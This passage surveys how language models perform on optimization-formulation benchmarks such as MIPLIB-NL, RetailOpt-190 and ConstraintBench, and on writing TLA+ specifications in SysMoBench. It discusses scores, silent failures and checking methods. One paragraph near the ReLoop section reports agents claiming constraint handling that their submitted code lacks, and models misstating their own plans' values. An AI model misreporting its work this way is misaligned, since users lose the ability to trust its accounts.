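Moving numbers into files without changing the problem is difficult. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to convert ordinary word problems into this format for training. They then checked the files for missing or altered numbers, had a second language model compare each converted problem with the original, and had a third model solve the converted problem. Only about 62% of the converted problems passed all three checks.

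The format also gives the language model more to do. In the farmer's problem from NL4Opt, it only has to copy numbers such as 50 minutes and $80 into the right places. In MIPLIB-NL, it has to open several files, match their columns to the indexes, and combine the data without seeing the full tables. This makes the test more realistic, since employees who write formulations do the same, but handling data files is a different skill from working out the rules.

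### Scores on MIPLIB-NL

Li and colleagues tested 14 language models and variants on MIPLIB-NL and ten earlier benchmarks. Nine were general-purpose and five had further training on optimization problems. Each had one attempt per problem to write a program for the solver Gurobi. An answer counted as correct if its value was within one part in a million of the known optimum. The scores exclude the 23 problems with no known optimum, either because no plan satisfies the constraints or because nobody has solved them yet.

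The following table gives the median accuracy of the 14 systems and the approximate size of the largest problems in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Median accuracy | Variables plus constraints in the largest problems |
|---|---|---|
| MAMO-Easy | 94.04% | 12 |
| NLP4LP | 91.85% | 9 |
| ReSocratic | 84.12% | 45 |
| NL4Opt | 78.73% | 8 |
| Bench4Opt | 68.75% | 1,200 |
| IndustryOR | 60.71% | 90 |
| LogiOR | 59.24% | 1,800 |
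| MAMO-Complex | 55.41% | 120 |
| ComplexOR | 50.00% | 45 |
| OptMATH | 36.42% | 900 |
| MIPLIB-NL | 21.91% | 1,200,000 |

Li and colleagues say that problems in earlier benchmarks mostly have 4 to 120 variables and constraints, while industrial problems have 1,000 to 1,000,000 or more. Language models score highest on the smallest problems and lowest on MIPLIB-NL, but between these extremes, size does not predict scores well. The median score is higher on LogiOR than on ComplexOR, even though LogiOR's problems are much larger. Some of the differences in scores also come from mistakes in the answer keys.

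Results for individual systems varied widely:

| System | NL4Opt, one attempt | MIPLIB-NL, one attempt | MIPLIB-NL, best of eight | MIPLIB-NL programs without a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.0% | 36.2% | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 78.0% | 30.0% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 41.6% |
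| OptMATH-Qwen2.5-32B | 79.4% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-32B | 87.9% | 1.4% | 11.9% | 52.4% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 97.0% |
| OptMATH-Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 90.5% |

The last four systems, which had further training on optimization problems, failed almost completely on MIPLIB-NL. They pull the mean over all 14 systems down to 17.85%, well below the median.

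Extra attempts helped little. With eight attempts at each problem, GPT-5.1 solved 42% of the problems at least once. If it had an independent 39% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved 98% at least once. GPT-5.1 therefore solved some problems fairly reliably and others hardly ever.

Li and colleagues also divided the problems by size:

| Variables plus constraints | Number of problems | Average accuracy |
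|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 46 | 32.3% |
| 500 to 999 | 21 | 22.2% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 72 | 24.9% |
| 10,000 or more | 84 | 20.4% |

Accuracy falls by about 12 percentage points from the smallest group to the largest, with a small rise in between. The group of 21 is too small to conclude much from its low score. The already low accuracy on problems with fewer than 500 variables and constraints stands out more.

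### How the answers failed

Li and colleagues sorted the failures of the nine general-purpose language models and variants into three kinds. In 48.3% of the failures the formulation was wrong, in 45.0% the program did not run properly, and in 6.7% the solver ran out of time.

Some of the programs failed for trivial reasons. In a network design problem with 231 cities, the language model wrote QuickSum instead of quicksum, the correct name of a Gurobi function. The program crashed, and the answer counted as wrong. This kind of mistake has nothing to do with understanding the problem, and a language model that could run its code and read the error message would probably correct it at once.

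Across all 14 systems, 47.6% of the programs for MIPLIB-NL gave no valid result, compared with 2.2% for NL4Opt. Programs that read several files and build many indexed constraints can crash in more places. Much of the gap between the two benchmarks therefore comes from failures that a user would notice immediately.

Silent failures are more dangerous. Common mistakes in the formulations included missing capacity or balance constraints, constraints that covered only part of an index range, and variables connected to the wrong data. In one problem, two robotic arms had to process parts in several passes. The language model's program allowed an arm to go from one pass on a part only to the next pass on that part. This ruled out schedules in which one arm does passes 1 and 3 and the other does pass 2. The program ran and reported a best profit of 310, but the true optimum was 345. The restriction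 would have been harmless with a single arm, because that arm would have to do every pass.

The share of these silent failures differed between language models. GPT-5.1 was right on 39% of the problems and gave no valid result on about 35%, so it returned a wrong answer that looked valid on roughly 26%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives about 45%. Its programs crashed less often, but the answers they returned were more likely to be wrong.

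The published breakdown groups index errors with other wrong formulations, so readers cannot tell how many failures index errors caused. Li and colleagues regard these errors as one of the main problems at this scale, and the cases they describe fit that view.

Some timeouts have less to do with the language model. *HeurEvo* (2026), a study of methods for problems with tight time limits, used six MIPLIB-NL problems on which Gurobi could not prove within two hours that it had found the best solution.

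### Size and the other differences

MIPLIB-NL differs from NL4Opt in its rules, subjects, sources and data format as well as its size, so comparing results on the two cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of the other differences. Researchers have still often taken these results as evidence about size. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), for instance, cites MIPLIB-NL as showing that language models with high scores on toy problems "fail catastrophically at industrial scale".

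The breakdown by size suggests that the number of constraints is not the main cause. On NL4Opt, where a typical problem has about five variables and constraints in total, the 14 systems averaged 79%. On the MIPLIB-NL problems with fewer than 500, they averaged 32%. Accuracy falls by only another 12 points as the problems grow up to thousands of times larger. The size groups also differ in other ways, so size may not explain all of those 12 points.

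This agrees with the results on OPT-Engine, where accuracy with solver code held up well as problems of the same kinds grew larger. Those problems follow textbook rules, whereas the rules in MIPLIB-NL are different and often unfamiliar.

The median MIPLIB-NL problem has only two groups of variables and three constraint families, close to NL4Opt's average of 2.83 constraints. The number of rules is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores on a typical problem, although it may matter for the most complicated ones, which have up to 14 constraint families. But a single MIPLIB-NL rule is harder to write than an NL4Opt constraint. "At most 500 acres in total" needs no index, while the rule about six consecutive watches needs a cadet, a starting period, a sum over the periods that follow, and a way to get from period 28 back to period 1.

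The data format is another part of the explanation, and here there is a direct experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on word problems with the numbers in the text. In a second run they used the same problems with the numbers in files, and in a third they used a mixture. They then measured pass@1 on MIPLIB-NL and on six benchmarks with the numbers in the text:

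| Training problems | MIPLIB-NL | Average of six text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the text | 16.8% | 69.6% |
| Numbers in files | 21.8% | 64.3% |
| Mixture | 23.6% | 71.4% |

Without any of this training, Qwen3-4B scored 7.7% on MIPLIB-NL. Training on plain text added nine points, and moving the numbers into files added another five. The five-point gain must come from practice with the file format rather than with larger problems, because all the training problems had started as word problems short enough to fit in a prompt. The larger gain from plain text suggests that general skill at writing formulations and code matters at least as much.

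Unfamiliar input may partly explain the near-zero scores of the earlier specialised systems. Their training problems had the numbers in the text, and almost none of SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B's programs for MIPLIB-NL gave a valid result, although all of its programs for NL4Opt did. Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than any of those systems, reached 23.6% after training that included files. But unfamiliar input cannot be the only cause, because more than half of OptMATH-Qwen2.5-32B's programs gave a valid result and most of those results were wrong.

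In their summary for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Li and colleagues attribute the low scores more broadly to scale, complex structure, the need to use data carefully and the difficulty of writing reliable solver code. The evidence is weaker for scale than for the other three.

A cleaner test would use the same problem at several sizes, with the same description and file format. This should be feasible, because MIPLIB-NL comes with programs that generate larger or smaller versions of its problems. If accuracy stayed level from 20 constraints to 200,000, the failures would have to come from the rules and the format. Li and colleagues have not reported such an experiment.

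### Later scores

Scores on MIPLIB-NL have not risen much since the first results in February 2026. In May, *OptSkills* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported 26.9% for an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent could run and revise its programs, and it had a library of written advice that it had built up from earlier problems. The paper compares the agent's score with the 22.4% that Li and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking. Without thinking, the same model had scored 23.8%, so the agent beat the better variant by only about three points. The largest problem the agent solved had 87,482 variables, which is further evidence that size alone does not make a problem unsolvable for a language model.

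Zhang and colleagues published a comparison of newer language models in September:

| Language model | NL4Opt | MIPLIB-NL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.2% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.7% | 32.3% |
| SDRL-Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.5% | 28.2% |

The researchers trained their own system, SDRL-Qwen3-32B, on a mixture of problems, some with numbers in the text and others with numbers in files. They rewarded it for solving a problem in different ways: with a solver, with an exact method written for that problem, or with an approximate search. Before this training, Qwen3-32B scored 10.5% on MIPLIB-NL. The trained version solved 45.0% with eight attempts per problem, so its failures were less likely than GPT-5.1's to persist across repeated attempts.

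These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues left out three problems with empty data files but kept all the others, including those with no known optimum, which may have lowered their scores slightly. Prompts also affect scores. When they gave the untrained Qwen3-4B a choice of three solution methods instead of telling it to use a solver, its average over seven benchmarks fell from 50.7% to 43.3%. Such differences may explain why GPT-5.5 scored ten points lower than the older GPT-5.1 did in February.

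The comparison also leaves out the strongest language models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and gives each system only one attempt without feedback. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current agents can do. But the gap persisted among the six tested language models released well after GPT-5.1, which all scored above 90% on NL4Opt and below 41% on MIPLIB-NL.

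Even MIPLIB-NL is easier than real work in one respect, because its tables already contain the numbers that the formulation needs. The company with 50 products would have to calculate demand and working hours from its sales records and machine logs before it could use them in any rule. *NLData2Opt*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests whether language models can both derive or predict such numbers from data and write the formulation.

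## Constraints that interact

A language model can write every constraint with the right indexes and sums and still get the overall formulation wrong, because the constraints affect one another. Most small benchmarks barely test this. In the farmer's problem from NL4Opt, land, watering and pesticide each have their own limit, and the constraint for one is the same whether or not the others exist. In a business, rules about storage, shelf life and delivery times all apply to the same stock.

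### A missing rule that leaves the answer unchanged

Suppose a shop sells 10 units of a product in each of three weeks. It can buy units for 1 each in the first week, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. With no other rules, the cheapest plan is to buy all 30 units in the first week, at a cost of 30.

Suppose that the product has a two-week shelf life, so the shop must sell each unit in the week it arrives or the week after. The shop can still buy 20 units in week 1 but must buy the last 10 in week 2, which raises the cost to 40. Suppose instead that the product keeps indefinitely but the stockroom can hold only 10 units from one week to the next. The best plan and its cost are the same as with the shelf-life rule. They are also the same when both rules apply, so a formulation that omits one of them still returns the right answer.

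Whether a missing rule shows depends on the numbers. This table gives the least cost for three different carry-over limits:

| Rules in the formulation | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shelf life only | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Carry-over limit only | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Both (correct) | 50 | 40 | 40 |

With a carry-over limit of 20, omitting the shelf life changes the best value from 40 to 30. With a limit of 5, omitting the carry-over limit changes it from 50 to 40. But with these demands and prices, no single limit exposes both omissions. If the limit is 10 or less, the carried stock always sells out the following week, so nothing gets old enough to expire. If it is 10 or more, the shelf life alone keeps the shop from carrying over more than 10 useful units. A benchmark that checks only the best value for one set of numbers can therefore accept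 a formulation with a rule missing.

Combining rules can also change how each one has to be written. Without a shelf life, one stock variable per week is enough. With a shelf life, the formulation has to track how many weeks each unit has left, so the stock variable needs a second index, k, and the storage rule needs a sum:

```
no shelf life:      stock[t] ≤ limit
with a shelf life:  (sum over k of stock[t,k]) ≤ limit
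```

When products expire, a storage limit must apply to the total stock across all age groups. If the language model limits each group separately, a product with a three-week life can have two groups of 10 units in a stockroom that holds 10. Shelf life also changes the purchase and sales rules. New units enter the freshest group, sales can come from any group, and unsold units in the oldest group become waste. A language model may pass one test on storage and another on shelf life without ever having to add the age groups together.

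### Silent failures on RetailOpt-190

A program with a missing or garbled rule fails silently if it still runs and returns a solution. For example, if the program omits the shelf-life limit, the solver can report a plan full of expired stock as optimal. The plan is feasible, meaning it satisfies every constraint in the program, even though it violates the omitted limit.

To measure how often this happens, *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces RetailOpt-190, a benchmark of 190 problems about ordering and distributing goods at the lowest cost. The problems come from 38 templates, each with five sets of numbers, and combine rules such as shelf lives, storage limits, delivery delays, minimum orders and substitution between products. The rules interact much as in the shop example: a short shelf life limits how much stock is useful, tight storage limits how early the retailer can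 buy, and a delivery delay forces it to order early anyway.

Lian and colleagues describe a typical problem as having 3 to 5 products, 4 to 8 periods and 10 to 30 constraints. They derived all the templates from a larger base scenario with three products, five distribution centres and 20 weeks. Their reference formulation of that scenario has about 5,400 variables when written out in full. It is still small in the way that matters most for a language model, because it needs only a few rules and the full prompt, including all the data, is a few pages long.

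They tested five language models in early 2026. An answer counted as correct if its cost was within 0.01% of the reference value, or within 1% for one family of problems with whole-number decisions. With a direct request for a program, the results were:

| Language model | Program returned a feasible solution | Answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% |
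| OptMATH-Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a feasible solution for 91.1% of the problems but got only one of the 190 right. A user who judged the five models by whether their programs ran would have thought it the best. Counting answers within 1% of the reference as correct raises its score only to 3.7%.

The results from the three smaller language models provide little evidence about how constraints interact, because almost none of their programs worked. Qwen3-32B scored 43% on IndustryOR, another benchmark in the same study, so it can write solver code. It may have failed on the retail problems because of their length or format rather than their rules.

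Several of the mistakes that Lian and colleagues describe involve the links between rules. One is to charge a storage cost for units that expire at the end of the week, even though the waste cost already covers them. Another is to leave the older age groups without a starting value of zero. The solver can then use unlimited free stock, and the total cost falls to almost nothing. In pilot tests with four leading language models, about 35% of attempts reversed the direction of substitution, for example by letting basic goods replace premium ones.

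### The same rules with tighter limits

Results varied widely between the eight families of problems. The table shows the share of correct answers from a direct request and from the full ReLoop method, which adds a structured prompt, checks and repairs:

| Family | Problems | Claude Opus 4.6, direct | Claude Opus 4.6, ReLoop | DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | DeepSeek-V3.2, ReLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
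| Core operations | 20 | 55.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Product range and substitution | 30 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Scarce resources | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Changing demand and supply | 30 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Extreme shortages | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Delivery delays and order sizes | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Networks of sites | 30 | 20.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
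| Returns and labour | 20 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

The contrast between core operations and scarce resources is the most informative. The scarce-resource templates keep the rules of the base scenario and change only the numbers, for example by cutting storage to 30% of its original level. Lian and colleagues list capacity limits as present but not binding in the core problems, so the limits do not affect the best plan there. A program that left out or misstated a capacity rule could pass the core problems and fail the scarce-resource ones. Similarly, the error from a missing shelf life shows up when the carry-over limit is 20 but not when it is 10.

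Claude Opus 4.6 with ReLoop solved 19 of the 20 core problems but none of the scarce-resource problems. Size cannot explain this difference. The scarce-resource problems cover only 20 weeks, while the core problems it solved include at least four of the five that cover 52 weeks and have about 14,000 variables.

But some of the zeros may have another cause. An example prompt published by Lian and colleagues divides each product's supply among the five centres in fixed proportions, whereas their reference formulation leaves the proportions open. Both versions have the same lowest cost when storage is ample, but their lowest costs can differ when storage is tight. If the scarce-resource prompts contain the same instruction, the results of programs that followed it may not match the answer key. This would not explain the failures on the template that cuts production and makes storage almost unlimited.

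In their June 2026 survey, Peran and colleagues rate RetailOpt-190's reference answers as hand-verified, but the best result they list is 31.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with ReLoop. Language models released since then may well do better.

### Many rules and interacting rules

A language model can also fail because it has many rules to follow, even if the rules are unrelated. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured this effect in 15 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. The models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked each rule.

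With eight rules, the texts satisfied an average of 41% of the rules, but only 5.7% of the texts satisfied all eight. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two rules always fail together. The drop therefore comes mostly from errors accumulating across rules, as in the formula pⁿ, where p is the chance of satisfying one rule and n is the number of rules. GPT-5.5, the best language model, followed every rule in at least half of its texts when given up to six rules, but not when given more.

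The test's design made interaction between rules unlikely. Vasileva discarded combinations that no text could satisfy, about 98% of them at 12 rules, and the remaining combinations tend to contain rules that don't interfere with each other. The result shows that having many rules is a problem in itself, so a low score on a problem with many constraints doesn't by itself show that interaction caused it.

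Better evidence comes from comparisons that hold the number of rules nearly constant. One is between the core and scarce-resource problems in RetailOpt-190. Another comes from OPT-Engine, where accuracy dropped when Chen and colleagues added one or two conditions, some of which changed an existing rule. For example, if taking a certain item reduces a knapsack's weight limit, the limit depends on a decision, so the language model can no longer copy the standard constraint and add another line below it. Neither comparison fully isolates interaction, since unfamiliar conditions may also be harder to write on their own.

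### Finding a plan without a solver

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models could satisfy interacting constraints when they had to find the plan themselves. It used 200 planning tasks, 20 in each of ten fields. In one task, a car dealership group had to choose which parts centres to open. Two of the centres could not both operate, and opening a third meant opening a fourth. Each choice also affected costs, capacity and distances to customers.

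The language models received the full description in words and had one attempt, without a solver or feedback. A program checked every constraint and recalculated the objective. A plan counted as optimal if it was feasible and its objective value was within 0.1% of the best value, which Gurobi had proved optimal in advance.

GPT-5.2-pro did best, with feasible plans for 65.0% of the tasks and optimal plans for 30.5%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was at the bottom, with 44.5% and 8.5%. When plans were feasible, they were usually good, with average values between 89% and 96% of the optimum. Satisfying all the constraints at once was the harder part in most fields:

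| Field | Feasible, average of six | Optimal, average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 10.8% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% |
| Portfolio optimization | 66.7% | 10.0% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% |
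| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Tso and colleagues link the differences partly to how the constraints interact. In production mix, the constraints are fairly independent. In crew assignment, each worker's hours count towards both task coverage and workload balance, and qualifications limit who can do what, so fixing one problem easily creates another. Only one of the 120 crew plans was feasible.

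The evidence from the errors is more mixed. Nearly half of the 4,314 violations occurred in project planning and bin packing, where the most common mistakes look like misreadings. In project planning, all six language models gave tasks too little time on almost every problem. In bin packing, they put items into bins that did not exist. When every model makes the same error on nearly every problem, the description may also be unclear. Facility location had the highest share of feasible plans although its constraints interact, perhaps because many different plans satisfy them. ConstraintBench has only 20 problems per field, and the fields were not designed to be equally difficult, so it cannot show how much of the variation between them is due to interaction.

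A study of power grids separates individual limits from joint ones more cleanly. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, asked open language models with 8 or about 32 billion parameters to set the generators and voltages of a grid so as to meet demand at the lowest cost. The grids had 14, 30 or 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and users connect. The answers had to satisfy three kinds of constraint:

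- each generator's output must stay within its own limits;
- the voltage at each bus must stay within its own limits;
- the power entering and leaving each bus must balance, which depends on the voltages at that bus and all the buses connected to it.

On the two smaller grids, the language models met the generator and voltage limits almost every time. In most tests, they met the power-balance constraints at only 0.1% to 12% of the buses. The best result was 24.6%, on the 30-bus grid, after further training that rewarded answers for the share of constraints they satisfied. Training on correct solutions improved the answers' formatting and brought their numbers closer to the right values, but hardly increased the share of satisfied constraints.

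The overall scores of 55% to 60% hide this pattern. About 40% of the checks concerned power balance, so a system could score about 60% by meeting every individual limit without balancing any bus. Meeting those limits only requires choosing numbers between a stated minimum and maximum, which takes no knowledge of the rest of the grid.

Power balance is also much harder to calculate. Solvers find the right values by repeatedly solving large systems of equations, and the language models had no tools for this. Bernier and colleagues acknowledge that the test partly measures calculation. Their results show that a plan can satisfy a high share of the constraints and still be unusable, but they are weak evidence about whether a stronger language model could write the same constraints correctly for a solver.

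### Testing a formulation by changing its data

With a solver, the plan will satisfy whatever constraints the program contains, and the remaining question is whether any are missing. ReLoop includes a perturbation test that looks for missing rules without knowing the right answer. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads the problem description and lists up to ten constraints and up to ten cost or revenue terms, along with the parameters that control them.
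2. The solver runs the program with the original data and records the best value.
3. ReLoop changes one parameter sharply and runs the program again. It multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, demands and revenues by 100, and other parameters by 0.01.
4. If the best value moves by less than 5%, ReLoop treats the rule or term as probably missing. If it moves by more than 30%, or a changed constraint leaves no feasible plan, the rule is probably present. Between 5% and 30%, ReLoop records the result as uncertain and does nothing.
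5. The language model receives the evidence about anything that seems to be missing and revises the program, in up to three rounds.

In the shop example, the test changes the carry-over limit from 10 to 0.01. With a correct formulation, the shop now has to buy almost everything in the week of sale, and the cost rises about 50%, from 40 to 59.98. If the program omits the limit, the cost stays at 40. Comparing the program's original answer with the correct one would not reveal this omission, because both are 40.

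ReLoop raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 on RetailOpt-190 from 22.6% to 31.1%, but the perturbation test contributed nothing to this gain. Lian and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured the share of correct answers on RetailOpt-190 and on MAMO-Complex, whose problems are shorter and have more separate constraints:

| Method | RetailOpt-190, Claude | RetailOpt-190, DeepSeek | MAMO-Complex, Claude | MAMO-Complex, DeepSeek |
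|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 22.6% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| + structured prompt | 31.1% | 3.7% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| + repair of programs that fail | 31.1% | 5.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| + perturbation test | 31.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 62.6% |

The structured prompt had the language model analyse the problem, write out the mathematics, turn it into code and check that nothing was missing. All of Claude's gain on RetailOpt-190 came from this prompt. The perturbation test helped on MAMO-Complex, where a typical error was a single missing constraint or cost.

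On RetailOpt-190, ReLoop also turned many visible failures into wrong answers with no error message. The share of Claude's programs that returned a feasible solution rose from 72.1% to 100%, but the share that gave a wrong answer without an error message rose from 49.5% to 68.9%.

The test misses several kinds of error. If the program has a price of 2.2 where it should have 2, the cost still responds to every change, so the program passes. A storage rule that limits each age group separately passes for the same reason. Lian and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures on RetailOpt-190 to programs that describe a different but consistent problem and respond plausibly when the data change. The test can also overlook a rule because the language model that wrote the program also lists the rules to check. If it left the shelf life out of the program, it may leave it off the list too.

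ReLoop also misses some errors because it rejects any revision that moves the best value by more than 4%. This rule limits the damage from bad repairs, but it also blocks the repairs that matter most. In the shop example with a carry-over limit of 20, correctly adding the missing shelf life raises the cost from 30 to 40, so ReLoop would reject the correction.

A language model's own account of its work cannot replace such tests. *Opti-Agent-Bench* lists typical failures of agents on business problems, and one of them is reporting constraint handling that the submitted code does not contain. In ConstraintBench, each of the six language models misstated the value of its own plan on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks.

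### Testing a program against a partner

In *OptiLoop*, Xu, Wang and Dinh (2026) developed a related test at Amazon for companies that plan together without sharing their data. Each company has its own planning program. A coordinator proposes order quantities and prices, both programs respond, and the process repeats until they agree. In the experiments, a language model wrote one program, and the other was a trusted program written by hand.

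The exchange shows whether the generated program responds sensibly. For example, if the coordinator offers more money for extra units, the program should not offer fewer. Other checks look for costs that appear in the data but not in the code. Xu and colleagues ran 40 test scenarios five times and counted a generated program as successful if its objective value was within 0.1% of a correct reference program's. The success rate was 45.0% for programs straight from the language model and 66.0% after checks that they ran and solved properly. It rose to 80.0% with the addition of the exchange and repairs based on it, and to 93.0% when the language model could also use lessons from 40 earlier scenarios.

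These scores are much higher than those on RetailOpt-190, but the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and the training and test scenarios shared many building blocks. The 14 remaining failures came from six scenarios. Some involved unusual costs or ambiguous descriptions. In others, which combined familiar rules about stock, shared capacity, delivery routes and service levels, the program left out a constraint, applied one at the wrong level or added up the wrong variables.

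## Textbook templates and real systems

Many toy problems are textbook exercises with new names and numbers. A language model that recognises the exercise can write the standard solution and fill in the numbers without working out why each part is there. This is enough to solve the farmer's problem from NL4Opt, because dividing land between two crops is a classic exercise.

Recalling a textbook solution causes errors when the problem differs from the textbook version. This happened on the HumanEval problem about nested brackets and probably on the OPT-Engine problems with added conditions. A real system differs from the textbook design in many places, because engineers adapt standard designs to make them faster or to fit their other software.

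A wrong answer rarely shows whether a language model recalled a textbook template or made some other mistake. Formal software specifications written by the model give clearer evidence, because researchers can compare them step by step with what the real software does.

### A spinlock in TLA+

A specification is a formal description of how a system behaves. TLA+ is a language for specifying systems in which several things happen at once, such as programs with many threads (parts that run side by side) or databases spread over many servers. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use it to find errors that occur only when events happen in an unusual order, and that ordinary tests therefore tend to miss.

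A spinlock is one of the simplest systems of this kind. It lets only one thread at a time use some shared data, and a thread that finds the lock taken keeps trying until the lock is free. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, show the code of a spinlock from the operating system Asterinas beside a TLA+ specification that an AI system wrote from it. In simplified notation, the specification is:

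```
variables:  the lock is free or taken
            each thread is idle, trying, spinning or holding
start:      the lock is free and every thread is idle

StartLock(t):  if t is idle, t becomes trying
Acquire(t):    if t is trying or spinning:
                   lock free  → lock becomes taken, t becomes holding
                   lock taken → t becomes spinning
Unlock(t):     if t is holding, t becomes idle and the lock becomes free

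invariant:  at most one thread is holding
```

A state is the value of every variable at one moment. StartLock, Acquire and Unlock are actions, and each changes the state in a single step. The last line is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the system can reach.

A program called TLC can check the invariant by beginning with the starting state and applying every possible action until it finds no new states. With two threads, the variables have 32 combinations of values, but the actions can reach only 14 of them. The two threads do not hold the lock at the same time in any of those 14.

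Anyone writing a specification has to decide what counts as one step. In the Asterinas code, a thread checks the lock and takes it in a single operation, so Acquire is one action. If the specification used one action to check that the lock is free and another to take it, two threads could both check before either took it. Both would then hold the lock, a bug that the real code does not have.

### Four checks on eleven systems

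SysMoBench tests whether AI systems can write TLA+ specifications from source code. It covers eleven pieces of software, from 175 to 5,360 lines long. Four come from Asterinas, four are distributed systems such as Etcd and ZooKeeper, and a tool called PGo generated the other three. The scoring has four stages:

1. **Syntax:** A parser checks that the specification is valid TLA+.
2. **Execution:** TLC runs the specification. The score is the share of its actions that occur without an error.
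3. **Conformance:** The researchers add logging statements to the real software, run it and record what it does. TLC then checks whether the specification allows the recorded behaviour. The score is the share of the software's logged actions that the check covers without a mismatch.
4. **Invariants:** TLC checks properties that experts chose for each system, such as the rule that at most one thread holds the lock.

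A specification reaches the last two stages only if its syntax is valid and it runs without errors. Each language model had five attempts, and the best result counted. Specifications that did not compile or run could go through up to three rounds of corrections.

The table compares 2025 results for the spinlock (213 lines of code) and the part of Etcd that implements Raft (2,159 lines). Etcd is a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Raft is a published protocol in which the servers elect a leader that decides the order of changes.

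| System | Language model | Syntax | Execution | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 80% | 85.71% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Etcd Raft | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 25% | 7.69% | 69.23% |
| | GPT-5 | 47.87% | – | – | – |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | – | – | – |
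| | DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | – | – | – |

Claude's conformance score on Etcd Raft corresponds to one action in 13. Its invariant score is much higher, but a specification in which little happens breaks few rules. For example, if no thread can ever take a lock, two threads can never hold it at the same time. Rules like this one, which forbid something bad, are safety properties. Liveness properties require something good to happen eventually, such as every thread releasing the lock it took. Across the benchmark, the specifications violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties.

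The Etcd code is ten times as long as the spinlock code, so size may explain part of the drop. Cheng and colleagues also point to distracting detail in the code, the complexity of Raft, and the difficulty of expressing nested data in TLA+. But the language models also did badly on the PGo programs, two of which have only 175 and 281 lines. Machine-generated code is repetitive, and many of its variable names don't indicate what the variables are for. Even short code can therefore be hard to specify because it looks unfamiliar.

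The language models also sometimes imitated classic TLA+ specifications and left out what was particular to the system. A second method, which translated the code statement by statement before assembling a specification, raised Claude's conformance on Etcd Raft to 15.38%. The researchers think staying close to the code kept the model from inventing logic.

The conformance check can fail a correct specification that is less detailed than the recordings. However, when Cheng and colleagues made ten variants of correct specifications of the spinlock and Etcd Raft, with different names and levels of detail, all ten got full marks.

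The language models also had a lot of help. A TLA+ user who reviewed the benchmark on the blog emptysqua.re notes that the prompt for Etcd Raft lists which actions to include and which to leave out. The reviewer thinks anyone who could write those instructions would already have done most of the work. The researchers also picked out the relevant 2,159 lines, whereas an engineer would start with the whole codebase.

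### Votes that ZooKeeper overwrites

The SysMoBench team described its tests of newer language models in *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, published in May 2026 by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems research. The article begins with a specification of Etcd's version of Raft that Claude had written some months earlier. The specification had valid syntax and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the one from the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little specific to Etcd. For example, Etcd servers normally hold a preliminary vote before they start an election, a step that the Raft paper's specification does not include.

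Nearly all the newer language models wrote valid TLA+. Execution scores ranged from 30% to 92%. Scores averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. Gemini 3.1 had the highest invariant score, at 81%.

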